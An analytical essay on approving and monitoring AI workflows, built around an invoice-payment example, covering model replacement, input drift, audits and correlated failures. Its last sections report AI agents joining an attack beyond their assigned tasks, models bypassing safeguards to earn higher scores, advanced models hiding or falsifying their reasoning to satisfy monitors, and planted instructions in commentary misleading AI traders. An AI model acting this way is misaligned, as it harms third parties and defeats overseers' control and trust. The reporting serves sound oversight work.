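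Running a case ten times on each version can detect only large changes. If a case passed all ten times with the old version and five times with the new one, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03). If it passed six times with the new version, chance would remain plausible (p = 0.09). Checking dozens of cases will also produce a few apparent changes by chance. The company should therefore use repeated runs mainly to investigate particular cases. The random cases matter because, as Xu and Wu found, comparing one answer from each model can miss more than half of the regressions.

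Severe regressions might include paying the wrong account, paying twice or paying too much. Matching a payment to the wrong month's order would be moderate, because staff can usually correct it without recovering any money. An unnecessary review would be minor. If a severe error also occurs when the company reruns the old version, the workflow already has a fault that the first test missed. The company should then stop paying such invoices automatically straight away.

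Rollback works only while the supplier still runs the old model. If the company switches models on the last day before shutdown, its only fallback is the clerks. It should aim to finish at least a month earlier and save the old prompt and settings with the old version, since the new prompt may not suit the old model. Rolling back also causes regressions. Yu and colleagues found that, with the simple prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of judgements, while moving back lost 21.8%.

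### Suspending an agent when its model changes

In *Recursive Governance*, Advaith Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter rule for agents in banks. Software would check with the supplier which model version an agent uses, hourly for the riskiest agents and weekly for the least risky. If the version changed, the software would suspend the agent immediately and discard the record of its normal behaviour. The agent could return only after passing its tests again, and nobody could waive this requirement for the two higher-risk groups.

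The rule makes the safe outcome automatic, so nobody has to notice the change and a manager under pressure can't postpone testing. The rule also matches the invoice certificate, which lists the model as an essential variable.

However, a sudden suspension can be disruptive. If suspending automatic payment adds 80 invoices a day to the company's backlog, 800 more will be waiting after ten working days. If many workflows use the same model, they all stop at once. For an app that tells patients how much insulin to take, an unplanned stop could itself be dangerous.

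The rule also misses changes to a model that keeps the same name, as with the faults in Claude Sonnet 4. An agent checked hourly could run for up to an hour on an untested version. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested other parts of their system in a simulation with 17 invented agents but did not simulate a model change.

The invoice program can apply the rule more simply by checking the reported version name before every payment and refusing to pay if it isn't the approved one. Suspension is then a backstop for unplanned changes. For planned changes, the company should requalify the new version while the old one is running, so the workflow never has to stop.

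### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

Suppliers' timetables leave little time to approve a replacement model. Sixty days' notice is about 42 working days. Repeating the test on 2,995 invoices in shadow operation takes 15 working days, and someone may need another week to examine the disagreements. If the first attempt fails, a second on fresh invoices would use nearly all the remaining time. An outside approval that took as long as the FDA's would not fit within the notice period, so a change plan would have to be in place beforehand.

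Delaying the replacement also has drawbacks. If the new model really is one percentage point more accurate, keeping the old one in a workflow that handles 200 invoices a day means two extra errors a day, or about 250 over six months. An older model may also be easier to deceive with hidden instructions, and criminals have had longer to learn its weaknesses. But staff know the old model's usual mistakes and have adjusted the checks to catch them.

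The invoice company should probably wait a few months, because most of those 250 errors would be unnecessary reviews, while one payment to the wrong account could cost $5,000. Delay matters more when the old model's errors hurt people. If a model that summarises medical letters often misses diagnoses, and a new one misses far fewer, every month of testing leaves some claimants worse off. The agency should then assign more staff to finish testing sooner, and have caseworkers check more of the old model's summaries in the meantime.

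The company doesn't have to adopt every release. It could skip a version and test the next one directly against the version it uses now, which halves the testing. It can't rely on combining published comparisons for the two upgrades instead, because a case that improves in one upgrade may get worse in the next. A sensible routine would be to test a replacement once a year, or as soon as the supplier announces a shutdown, whichever comes first.

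### Which evidence the company can keep

Much of the original approval doesn't depend on the model. The program still blocks a $5,001 payment without a clerk, and its account can't change bank details. If nobody has altered that software, the company can keep the test results for those restrictions. The purpose, payment limits, severity classes and acceptance criteria also carry over.

The stored invoices and their correct answers also remain useful after the model is replaced, and may be the most valuable part of the workflow. The company should keep them on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool and its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move their tests and prompts as well as their models. The company also needs new difficult cases aimed at the replacement. Staff collected many of the stored cases because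 the old model got them wrong, so a new model can do well on them and still make mistakes that nobody has thought to test.

A new model needs new tests of error rate, consistency and resistance to hidden instructions, because the existing results describe the old model with its prompt. Any confidence threshold for sending invoices to a clerk also needs retesting, since 90% confidence from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another.

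The clerks' test results only partly carry over to a new model. A clerk who reliably spots the old model's misread digits may not notice when the new model picks the wrong company from a group. Before the switch, the company should test its clerks on errors the new model made during requalification.

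## When inputs or surroundings change and the workflow does not

The invoice workflow can get worse even if the company keeps the same model, prompt and workflow rules. Its test results reflect the invoices, accounting rules and clerks of one period, and all of these can change without anyone editing the workflow.

The simplest change is in the mix of cases. For instance, more invoices may arrive in Spanish, although the correct payment for each one stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls a change in inputs "data drift".

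The right answer for the same input can also change, which the same paper calls concept drift. Suppose the company becomes exempt from sales tax on 1 July. It should pay an invoice with $80 of tax in June but query an identical one in July.

People may also start to use the output differently or respond to it less, and measuring the model's accuracy would reveal neither change. A clerk who used to read every original invoice might, after a year of good results, look only at the fields the model extracted. *From model failure to system harm* cites studies in which people accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, and responded less to a colonoscopy program's prompts as procedures went on.

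### A change in the invoice mix

Suppose the company has tested invoices in Spanish and French and added them to the certificate as a separate input class. The workflow pays 0.2% of domestic invoices wrongly and 4% of foreign-language ones, and the certificate allows an overall error rate of 0.5%. If 5% of invoices are in a foreign language, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%.

The company then buys a business with many suppliers abroad, and the foreign-language share rises to 30%. The rate becomes

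0.70 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.34%.

The workflow handles each type of invoice as well as before, but at 200 invoices a day, wrong payments rise from about 16 a month to 56.

If the foreign-language share is s, the overall error rate is 0.2% + 3.8% × s, which exceeds the 0.5% limit when s is above about 7.9%. The company could cap that share as one of its operating limits. A separate error limit for each input class would be better, because under the overall limit the company approved a class in which one payment in 25 was wrong.

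### A sepsis model in new hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with software for patient records, released a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The program's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

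The program missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight patients with alerts had sepsis.

This was much worse than the performance Epic had reported, partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital could have found this difference before installing the program by asking how Epic had decided which patients had sepsis.

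Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better than the first at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92.

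The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alerts using Michigan's. More than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025.

### A software upgrade on X-ray machines

At the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, a change to someone else's software disrupted an AI program. Researchers ran the commercial program on 55,916 past examinations. At the supplier's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

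After the supplier set a new threshold for the site, the researchers noticed that the program's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The jump came at a different time on each X-ray machine, matching the date of that machine's software upgrade. Nobody had changed the AI program, and the human readers' recall rates stayed about the same. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, say the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see.

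The supplier then set separate thresholds for the old and new software. On examinations it had not used to set them, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, but the program found 277 of the 303 cancers instead of 298. A threshold change that corrects excessive false alarms can therefore make the program miss more cancers, and the people approving it need to see both figures.

Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems and found up to seven versions of workstation software in use on a single model of machine. An AI program approved for "Hologic machines" could receive images from several versions in one region. The software version is stored in each image file, so a workflow could check it and send images from an untested version to human readers. But manufacturers record the image-processing settings in different places, so someone has to write and maintain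 the check.

### An outdated picture of Excel users

Privacy rules can make it hard to tell what a workflow is receiving. Microsoft's engineers, for example, can't freely read the requests users send to its assistant for creating documents and spreadsheets. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution. Software inside the protected system labels each request on 21 features, such as task, tone, language and expected length, and only the labels leave.

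For each feature, the Microsoft researchers compare live requests with the requests in a test set:

alignment = 1 − d/d₀.

Here d is the distance between the two sets of labels, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly reshuffling the test set's proportions. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live use than chance. The researchers then average the features, giving less weight to those that overlap.

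For requests to create Excel files during one week of April 2026, the old hand-built test set scored 0.284, while a synthetic set designed to match live requests scored 0.917. The assistant's average accuracy rating was 3.71 out of 5 on the matched set, compared with 4.29 on the old set. Its reliability rating was 3.44 on the matched set, compared with 3.85 on the old set.

The old set had apparently made the assistant look better than it was. Staff had built that set to cover the product's functions, not to represent its users, so the comparison doesn't show that users changed over time. The comparison also relied on a language model's ratings, and the matched requests were synthetic. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it judged its current error rate by invoices it collected two years ago.

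### What monitoring can and cannot catch

The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward depends on detecting changes in inputs or surroundings in time. Law (2025) reports in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* that the agency asked companies how to do this. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), regulators encourage monitoring but give little specific guidance on methods.

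| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on inputs | A new mix of languages, file types or suppliers, often within a day | A change in the right answer, or in a feature nobody measures |
| Audits of sampled outputs | Wrong payments, whatever the cause | Rare errors, and invoices that never reached the workflow |
| Delayed outcomes | Errors that affected someone | Errors that nobody reports |
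| Periodic retesting | A hidden change in a hosted model | A change in live invoices, if the test cases stay the same |

**Checks on inputs.** When 5% of the company's 200 daily invoices are in a foreign language, it expects about ten such invoices a day. An alarm set at 20 a day would go off by chance roughly once every 18 months. If the share rose to 30%, the alarm would almost certainly go off on the first day, before anyone had audited a payment. False alarms would be more common in practice because suppliers send invoices in batches.

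The company can lower the threshold to detect smaller changes sooner, but it will get more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing a monitor.

A real change in inputs can also be harmless, as when a large supplier redesigns its invoices and the model reads them just as well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods for detecting shift tend to raise false alarms in such cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that input measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. No input check would detect the sales tax exemption, because the invoices look the same before and after it.

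**Audits.** A clerk can compare a random sample of payments with the original invoices. The calculation for clean test results also gives the size of an audit. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at a rate of 1.34%, the company needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9866 = 222.06,

or 223 invoices. The certificate requires a monthly sample but doesn't give its size. A sample of 50 would contain no errors about half the time.

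Even in an audit of 223 invoices, finding one error wouldn't show that the error rate had changed, because there would be a 58% chance of finding at least one at the old rate of 0.39%. To tell the two rates apart, the company could audit 1,000 invoices and raise an alarm if it found eight or more errors. This rule would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time at the old rate and detect the new rate about 96% of the time. But at 60 reviews a day, the audit would take one clerk 17 working days.

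Auditing each input class separately takes less checking. If the workflow gets 4% of foreign-language invoices wrong, checking 74 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a language-model workflow that extracted social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient had stable housing. Its output agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An auditing method that learned to concentrate on the weak categories needed fewer cases to show that the workflow fell short.

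A language model can grade far more outputs than a clerk. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) describes a service much like the invoice workflow. A model grades the extracted fields because privacy rules prevent staff from logging the documents. The service's dashboard showed quality scores of 100% for product names but 49.5% for ordinals (words such as "third"). If a score fell, staff would struggle to tell whether the extraction or the grading had gone wrong, because they would not have the documents to check.

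The grader may be poor. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) checked a model that judged whether another program had correctly turned questions into database queries. They measured the judge's agreement with people using kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on a harder set with extra disagreements, where the judge wrongly flagged 77.1% of the correct queries. A different model reached a kappa of 0.72.

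The company should therefore have clerks check a sample of the grader's passes as well as its failures. It can also combine the clerks' judgments with the grader's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that used a few human labels together with many from a model, and raised the alarm sooner after the researchers introduced harder questions.

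An audit of payments can't find invoices that never reached the workflow. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when the Aberdeen screening service later tried AI on current examinations, a session timeout in old software kept the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) from reaching the program. The invoice company can catch such a fault by comparing the number of invoices it received with the number the workflow processed.

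**Delayed outcomes.** Suppliers will eventually report some wrong payments, but they are more likely to complain about being paid too little than too much, so the company could miss most of its overpayments if it relied on complaints. In medicine the delay can be long. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women for 39 months to learn which had cancers the original screening missed.

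The nightly run of stored invoices can't reveal a change in live ones, so the company should also test the workflow on a new random sample of live invoices every quarter. It also has to update the stored answers when its rules change. After the tax exemption, a test against the old answers would count a wrong payment as correct.

The clerks' periodic tests with planted errors show whether they still read the original invoices, which none of these methods shows. The company can also record how long reviews take and how often clerks correct the model. On its own, a fall in corrections could mean either that the model is making fewer mistakes or that the clerks are missing more.

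### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't always mean the model has got worse. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a program to rank more than five million patients by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that the share of patients ranked in the top 10% who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2020. This meant about 18,288 more false positives.

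The inputs had shifted too, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not help. The published figures suggest that false positives rose because the share of all patients who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the cut-off still flagged one patient in ten. In both periods, the program found about 48% of the patients who were hospitalised or died. Flagging a smaller share of patients would probably reduce false positives more than rebuilding the model would.

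*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists the possible responses as reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system, depending on the risk. For the invoice company, the right response also depends on what has changed.

| What the company finds | Immediate response | Before the workflow returns to normal |
|---|---|---|
| More foreign-language invoices, with each class as accurate as before | Narrow the operating limits, so that clerks handle foreign-language invoices | Improve the workflow for that class and requalify it |
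| A change in the tax rules | Suspend automatic payment of invoices that include tax | Add a tax check and test it with corrected answers |
| Clerks missing planted errors | Give each clerk fewer reviews and have a second clerk check large payments | The clerks pass a new test |
| Wrong payments with no known cause | Suspend all automatic payments | Find the cause and repeat the full test on fresh invoices |

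Narrower limits would immediately bring the error rate on automatic payments back to 0.2%, without retesting the domestic invoices. But 30% of 200 invoices is 60 a day, which is one clerk's full limit. The company should have that clerk available in advance.

A tax error needs a faster response than a rise in ordinary misreadings because it would affect every invoice of that type. Recalibrating a threshold also changes the workflow, so the company has to retest it unless an approved change plan already covers the adjustment.

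Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) says that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, and recommends a named owner and "stop rules". The company could let any clerk stop automatic payments but let only the head of accounts payable restart them, because a mistaken restart could do much more harm than the few hours of extra work caused by a mistaken stop.

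### Whether a narrow workflow makes shift easier to detect

Supporters of workflow approval can argue that a company notices changes more easily when it knows what to expect. The foreign-language example supports this argument. The certificate lists the permitted languages, so a short program can count requests in other languages, and the company can send those to clerks without stopping the rest. The developer of a general chatbot has no list of proper inputs, so it can't treat a rise in Spanish requests as a fault.

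But the company can count only the features it thought to list. Engineers who listed the make and model of an X-ray machine would have missed the upgrade in Aberdeen. Microsoft's 21 features show that a company can monitor a fairly broad service in detail, so a service doesn't have to be narrow for the company to find a change in its inputs.

A narrow workflow also produces fewer cases. One that handles 20 invoices a day would take more than 11 working days to supply the 223 cases needed for an audit, even if a clerk checked every one.

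*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that hospitals should mostly monitor a model's capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. In its hypothetical example, three workflows write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the error reports from all three, it discovers that the omissions happen when the patient's record is very long.

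Combining audit results across workflows helps when the workflows share a fault. At a 1.34% error rate, an audit of 75 cases has a 64% chance of finding an error, while three such audits together have a 95% chance. If only one workflow has the fault, however, combining the results makes it harder to detect because its errors are averaged across all the workflows. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses still need their own monitoring. An organisation with several workflows can examine their results both separately and together.

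Certifying a narrow workflow therefore helps most in handling changes that the certificate anticipates and in limiting the response. It does little to reveal changes in features the certificate doesn't list, and it makes rare errors harder to detect from that workflow's cases alone.

### Where each site needs its own test

A workflow's cases can differ as much between sites as they do from one year to the next. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the model did worse at hospitals with more patients who had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A hospital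 therefore can't rely on another's results just because both belong to the same organisation.

Good results on past cases from several sites may not be enough to certify a workflow. Google's mammography program did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. When researchers then ran it on current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift that required new thresholds.

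People's requests to chatbots also differ by place. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared prompts using a similarity score, where lower scores mean larger differences. The score averaged 0.54 between time periods but only 0.05 between locations. The paper also reports a "73% average loss" in performance, but this is the share of head-to-head comparisons that small models lost to versions trained on more suitable prompts, not a fall in accuracy. The figure is weak evidence of how a large hosted model would perform at a new site.

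Local validation matters most where a site has its own equipment, patients or customers, forms, or definition of a correct answer. Each hospital should run its own test of a sepsis program, and each screening service should test its AI on every image-processing version it uses. The invoice company's subsidiaries need their own tests too, but two offices that share a mailbox, supplier list and team of clerks can probably rely on a single test.

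Small sites may struggle to collect enough cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs (1.96/0.1)² × 0.6 × 0.4, or 93 patients with sepsis. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 2.2% to 7.1% of visits involved sepsis, so finding 93 patients would take roughly 1,300 to 4,200 visits. A small hospital with 5,000 visits a year might need ten months. It could run the program in shadow mode during that time, or start with a threshold from a similar hospital and have staff keep doing their usual sepsis checks on every patient until the local results are ready.

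## Risks that approval workflow by workflow can miss

Careful testing at every site helps only with workflows that someone submits for approval. It also takes time, and each test covers only one workflow.

### Harms outside any approved workflow

Workflow approval doesn't cover people who never apply for a certificate, such as a criminal who steals a model or a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a convincing invoice. The invoice company's certificate limits what its own model can do, but it has no effect on the chatbot that wrote the false invoice.

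AI developers also use new models themselves before any customer can. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news outlet Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to control them in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the debate is about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

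The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply supports their concern about internal use. A spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Internal models already do important work.

If a developer kept its strongest model internal, no customer would submit a workflow that used it. A system that relied only on customers' certificates would therefore never examine the most capable models.

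Developers could certify their own internal workflows. An agent that checks code for a training run has a purpose, a set of tools and a list of things it shouldn't change, much like an invoice workflow. Certification could work for routine jobs, but it suits research less well because researchers often don't know in advance what they will ask a model to do. Someone also has to decide whether to continue training a model and how to secure it against theft, and these decisions aren't part of any particular workflow.

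The reply is stronger for misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the best place to defend against it is often where the harm would occur. By comparing bank details, the invoice company will catch many false invoices, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Agents that leave their assigned task

An agent in an approved workflow may also do something the certificate doesn't allow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had joined an attack on another company despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

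An agent can therefore understand its limits and still exceed them. Putting the certificate's purpose and limits in the prompt is worthwhile but gives only weak protection, as does testing that the agent can explain them correctly. The stated operating limits are reliable only to the extent that run-time limits enforce them.

The agent may also be able to reach more than the tools listed on the certificate. The company should have a security tester log in with the agent's credentials and try to reach other systems.

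Mills describes how models trained by trial and error can learn to bypass safeguards when cheating earns a higher score. Testing on ordinary cases may miss this behaviour, because cheating gains an agent the most when it can't finish the task honestly. The company should also test the agent on some invoices that have no correct payment and check whether it stops.

A well-designed workflow with a fixed sequence of steps leaves little room for any of this. The model in the invoice workflow returns a few fields and can't choose an action, so it would have great difficulty attacking anyone. That is a good reason to prefer fixed sequences, but many companies want agents that can plan. The safety of those agents depends on the software that confines them, and engineers can test only the escape routes they think of.

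The customer may also be unable to fix the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. If so, only the developer can fix the cause, and every workflow that uses the model may have the same problem.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

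A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This risk remains even if every workflow's certificate is accurate.

Suppose the invoice company grows until it has 200 approved workflows, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. It should expect an average of two failures a month. If the workflows fail independently, ten or more will fail in the same month only about once in 25,000 months. If they all use one model and fail only when it does, the average is still two a month, but all 200 fail together once every 100 months on average, and none fail in the other months.

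The tests behind each certificate would look the same in both cases, because they estimate how often one workflow fails, not which others fail with it. Each certificate also assumes that staff can take over if the workflow stops. Two clerks and some overtime may be enough to cover the invoice workflow, but the company is unlikely to have enough staff to cover 200 workflows at once.

Using several models should help, though less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

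Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers ranking applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, since good recruiters would also agree about which applicants are unqualified. But a test of one employer's workflow couldn't show how many applicants were rejected by every employer.

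Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the benefit of adding models. They studied trading decisions, and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between an asset's price and its true value didn't explain. If that part has variance σ² for each of N models, and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average is

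(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. For the seven models tested, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would reduce the variance by only about half. The correlation was higher between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation, although seven models are too few to rule out an effect.

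In a market simulation, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when the traders had good information. When every trader also received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market without AI traders. The experiment was set up to produce shared errors, because the commentary included an instruction to use the lower figure and each market contained only one AI model. The result still illustrates a risk for the invoice company. If 40 of its workflows read the same supplier list, one false entry could cause errors in all of them, whichever models they use.

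### How much a second model helps

Engineers have tried to reduce shared failures through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. It ran 48 versions of a missile-launch program on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same test case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent.

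Voting still helped. A single version failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups had no failures. Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer certificate might reduce shared failures even between different models.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain. Across 224 programming problems, voting among five versions of the code raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all five. A company that adds a second check should therefore use a different model for it.

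Some measurements of shared error are easy to overinterpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation comes from the way error is measured. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each would always be wrong by the same amount as the other.

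*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader objection that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement shrank and some of it became slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when compared only with one another, but similar when the comparison included other developers' models. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether question difficulty or real similarity explained the agreement across the full set of models.

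Workflows that fail on the same day are a problem for the invoice company whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If certain invoices are hard for every model, buying a second model won't help much, and those invoices should go to a clerk. If the models share a weakness because they were trained similarly, a model that is different enough could catch the errors.

It isn't obvious which models are different enough. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers. Shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 means no more than chance. After they allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, greater difference was only modestly associated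 with less shared error (a rank correlation of −0.216), but the direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. The company would learn more by running its candidate models on the same difficult invoices and counting the ones they all get wrong.

### The cost of 400 requalifications

If the company replaces its models twice a year, 200 workflows need 400 requalifications a year. If each takes ten working days of staff time, that is 4,000 days, or the work of about 18 full-time employees.

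To give an idea of the scale, US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from about 2,133 a year earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Part of the rise comes from broader reporting. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Several had finished, including NASA and the Labor Department, some had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

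Reviewers elsewhere also fall behind. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a study of health research ethics committees in Tanzania, the head of one committee's secretariat said that AI protocols often led to backlogs because there were too few staff. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that case-by-case audits of AI agents can't keep up because there are too few auditors and too little time.

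Lupo and colleagues propose that software continuously collect evidence from each system, score it as pass or fail, and combine the results for the whole organisation. This would cut clerical work, but a model can fail in ways that no automatic check covers, and a single pass rate could count a wrong payment the same as a missing form. They rated their framework on their own benchmark and demonstrated it by mapping Australian AI guidelines to one Microsoft product. This evidence supports the design more than the claim that it would save reviewers time.

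The company could sort its 200 workflows into 20 groups that share a prompt template, tools and type of input. Testing each group for ten days and checking each workflow for one day, both twice a year, would take 800 days of work a year instead of 4,000, which fewer than four employees could do.

The group test has to include cases from every workflow in the group. If one workflow supplies only 2% of the cases, it could fail badly without much effect on the group's average, just as errors on foreign-language invoices have little effect on the company's overall error rate. Nobody has defined groups of AI workflows the way welding codes define groups of metals, so the company should start with small groups.

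An organization can save more time by matching the amount of testing to each workflow's risk. A workflow that tidies up meeting notes could get an hour's check, while one that pays suppliers gets the full test.

**Splitting.** If minor tasks get lighter review, people have a reason to split a major task into parts that look minor. Suppose the personnel department wants AI to reject job applicants. It could submit one workflow that summarises applications, another that scores the summaries and a third that drafts rejection letters. None of them appears to decide anything, yet an error in a summary could lose someone a job. When one workflow's output feeds another, the company should review the whole chain together, including its final effect on a person or account.

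A department can also avoid review by reclassifying a use, although the change may only correct an earlier mistake. Counting reclassified uses won't show which happened, so someone outside the department should read the reasons for each change.

**Unapproved use.** If approval takes ten weeks, some employees will paste their documents into a public chatbot instead. That use has no payment limits, log or tested prompt. Suppose the approved workflow makes harmful errors in 0.1% of cases and improvised use makes them in 2%. If a tenth of the work moves to improvised use, the overall rate becomes

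0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%,

almost three times the certified rate. A demanding approval process can therefore make the company less safe. A quick route for low-risk work would reduce the temptation, and the company could let staff register what they already use without punishment. It would still need to block public chatbots from its payment systems.

### Model standards, approved organisations and registers

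| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum standard for models | Dangerous capabilities, theft and faults that many workflows share | Whether a model does a particular job well |
| Approval of the organisation | Repeated review of the same testing and change procedures | How often a particular workflow fails |
| A central register | Finding every workflow that uses a faulty or retiring model | Preventing the fault |

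A model would have to meet a minimum standard before any workflow could use it. Tests could check whether it resists hidden instructions and how it behaves when it can't complete a task. The developer would also have to secure the model against theft and tell customers about known faults. With two model replacements a year, these tests would run twice instead of 400 times, and the company could focus its own tests on the job.

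Neither the EU's duties for models nor the FDA's proposed master file would make a model pass such tests before customers could use it.

A minimum standard relies on tests, and a deceptive model might pass them. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Meeting the standard should therefore be required for workflow approval, but it should never be a reason to loosen the limits on a workflow.

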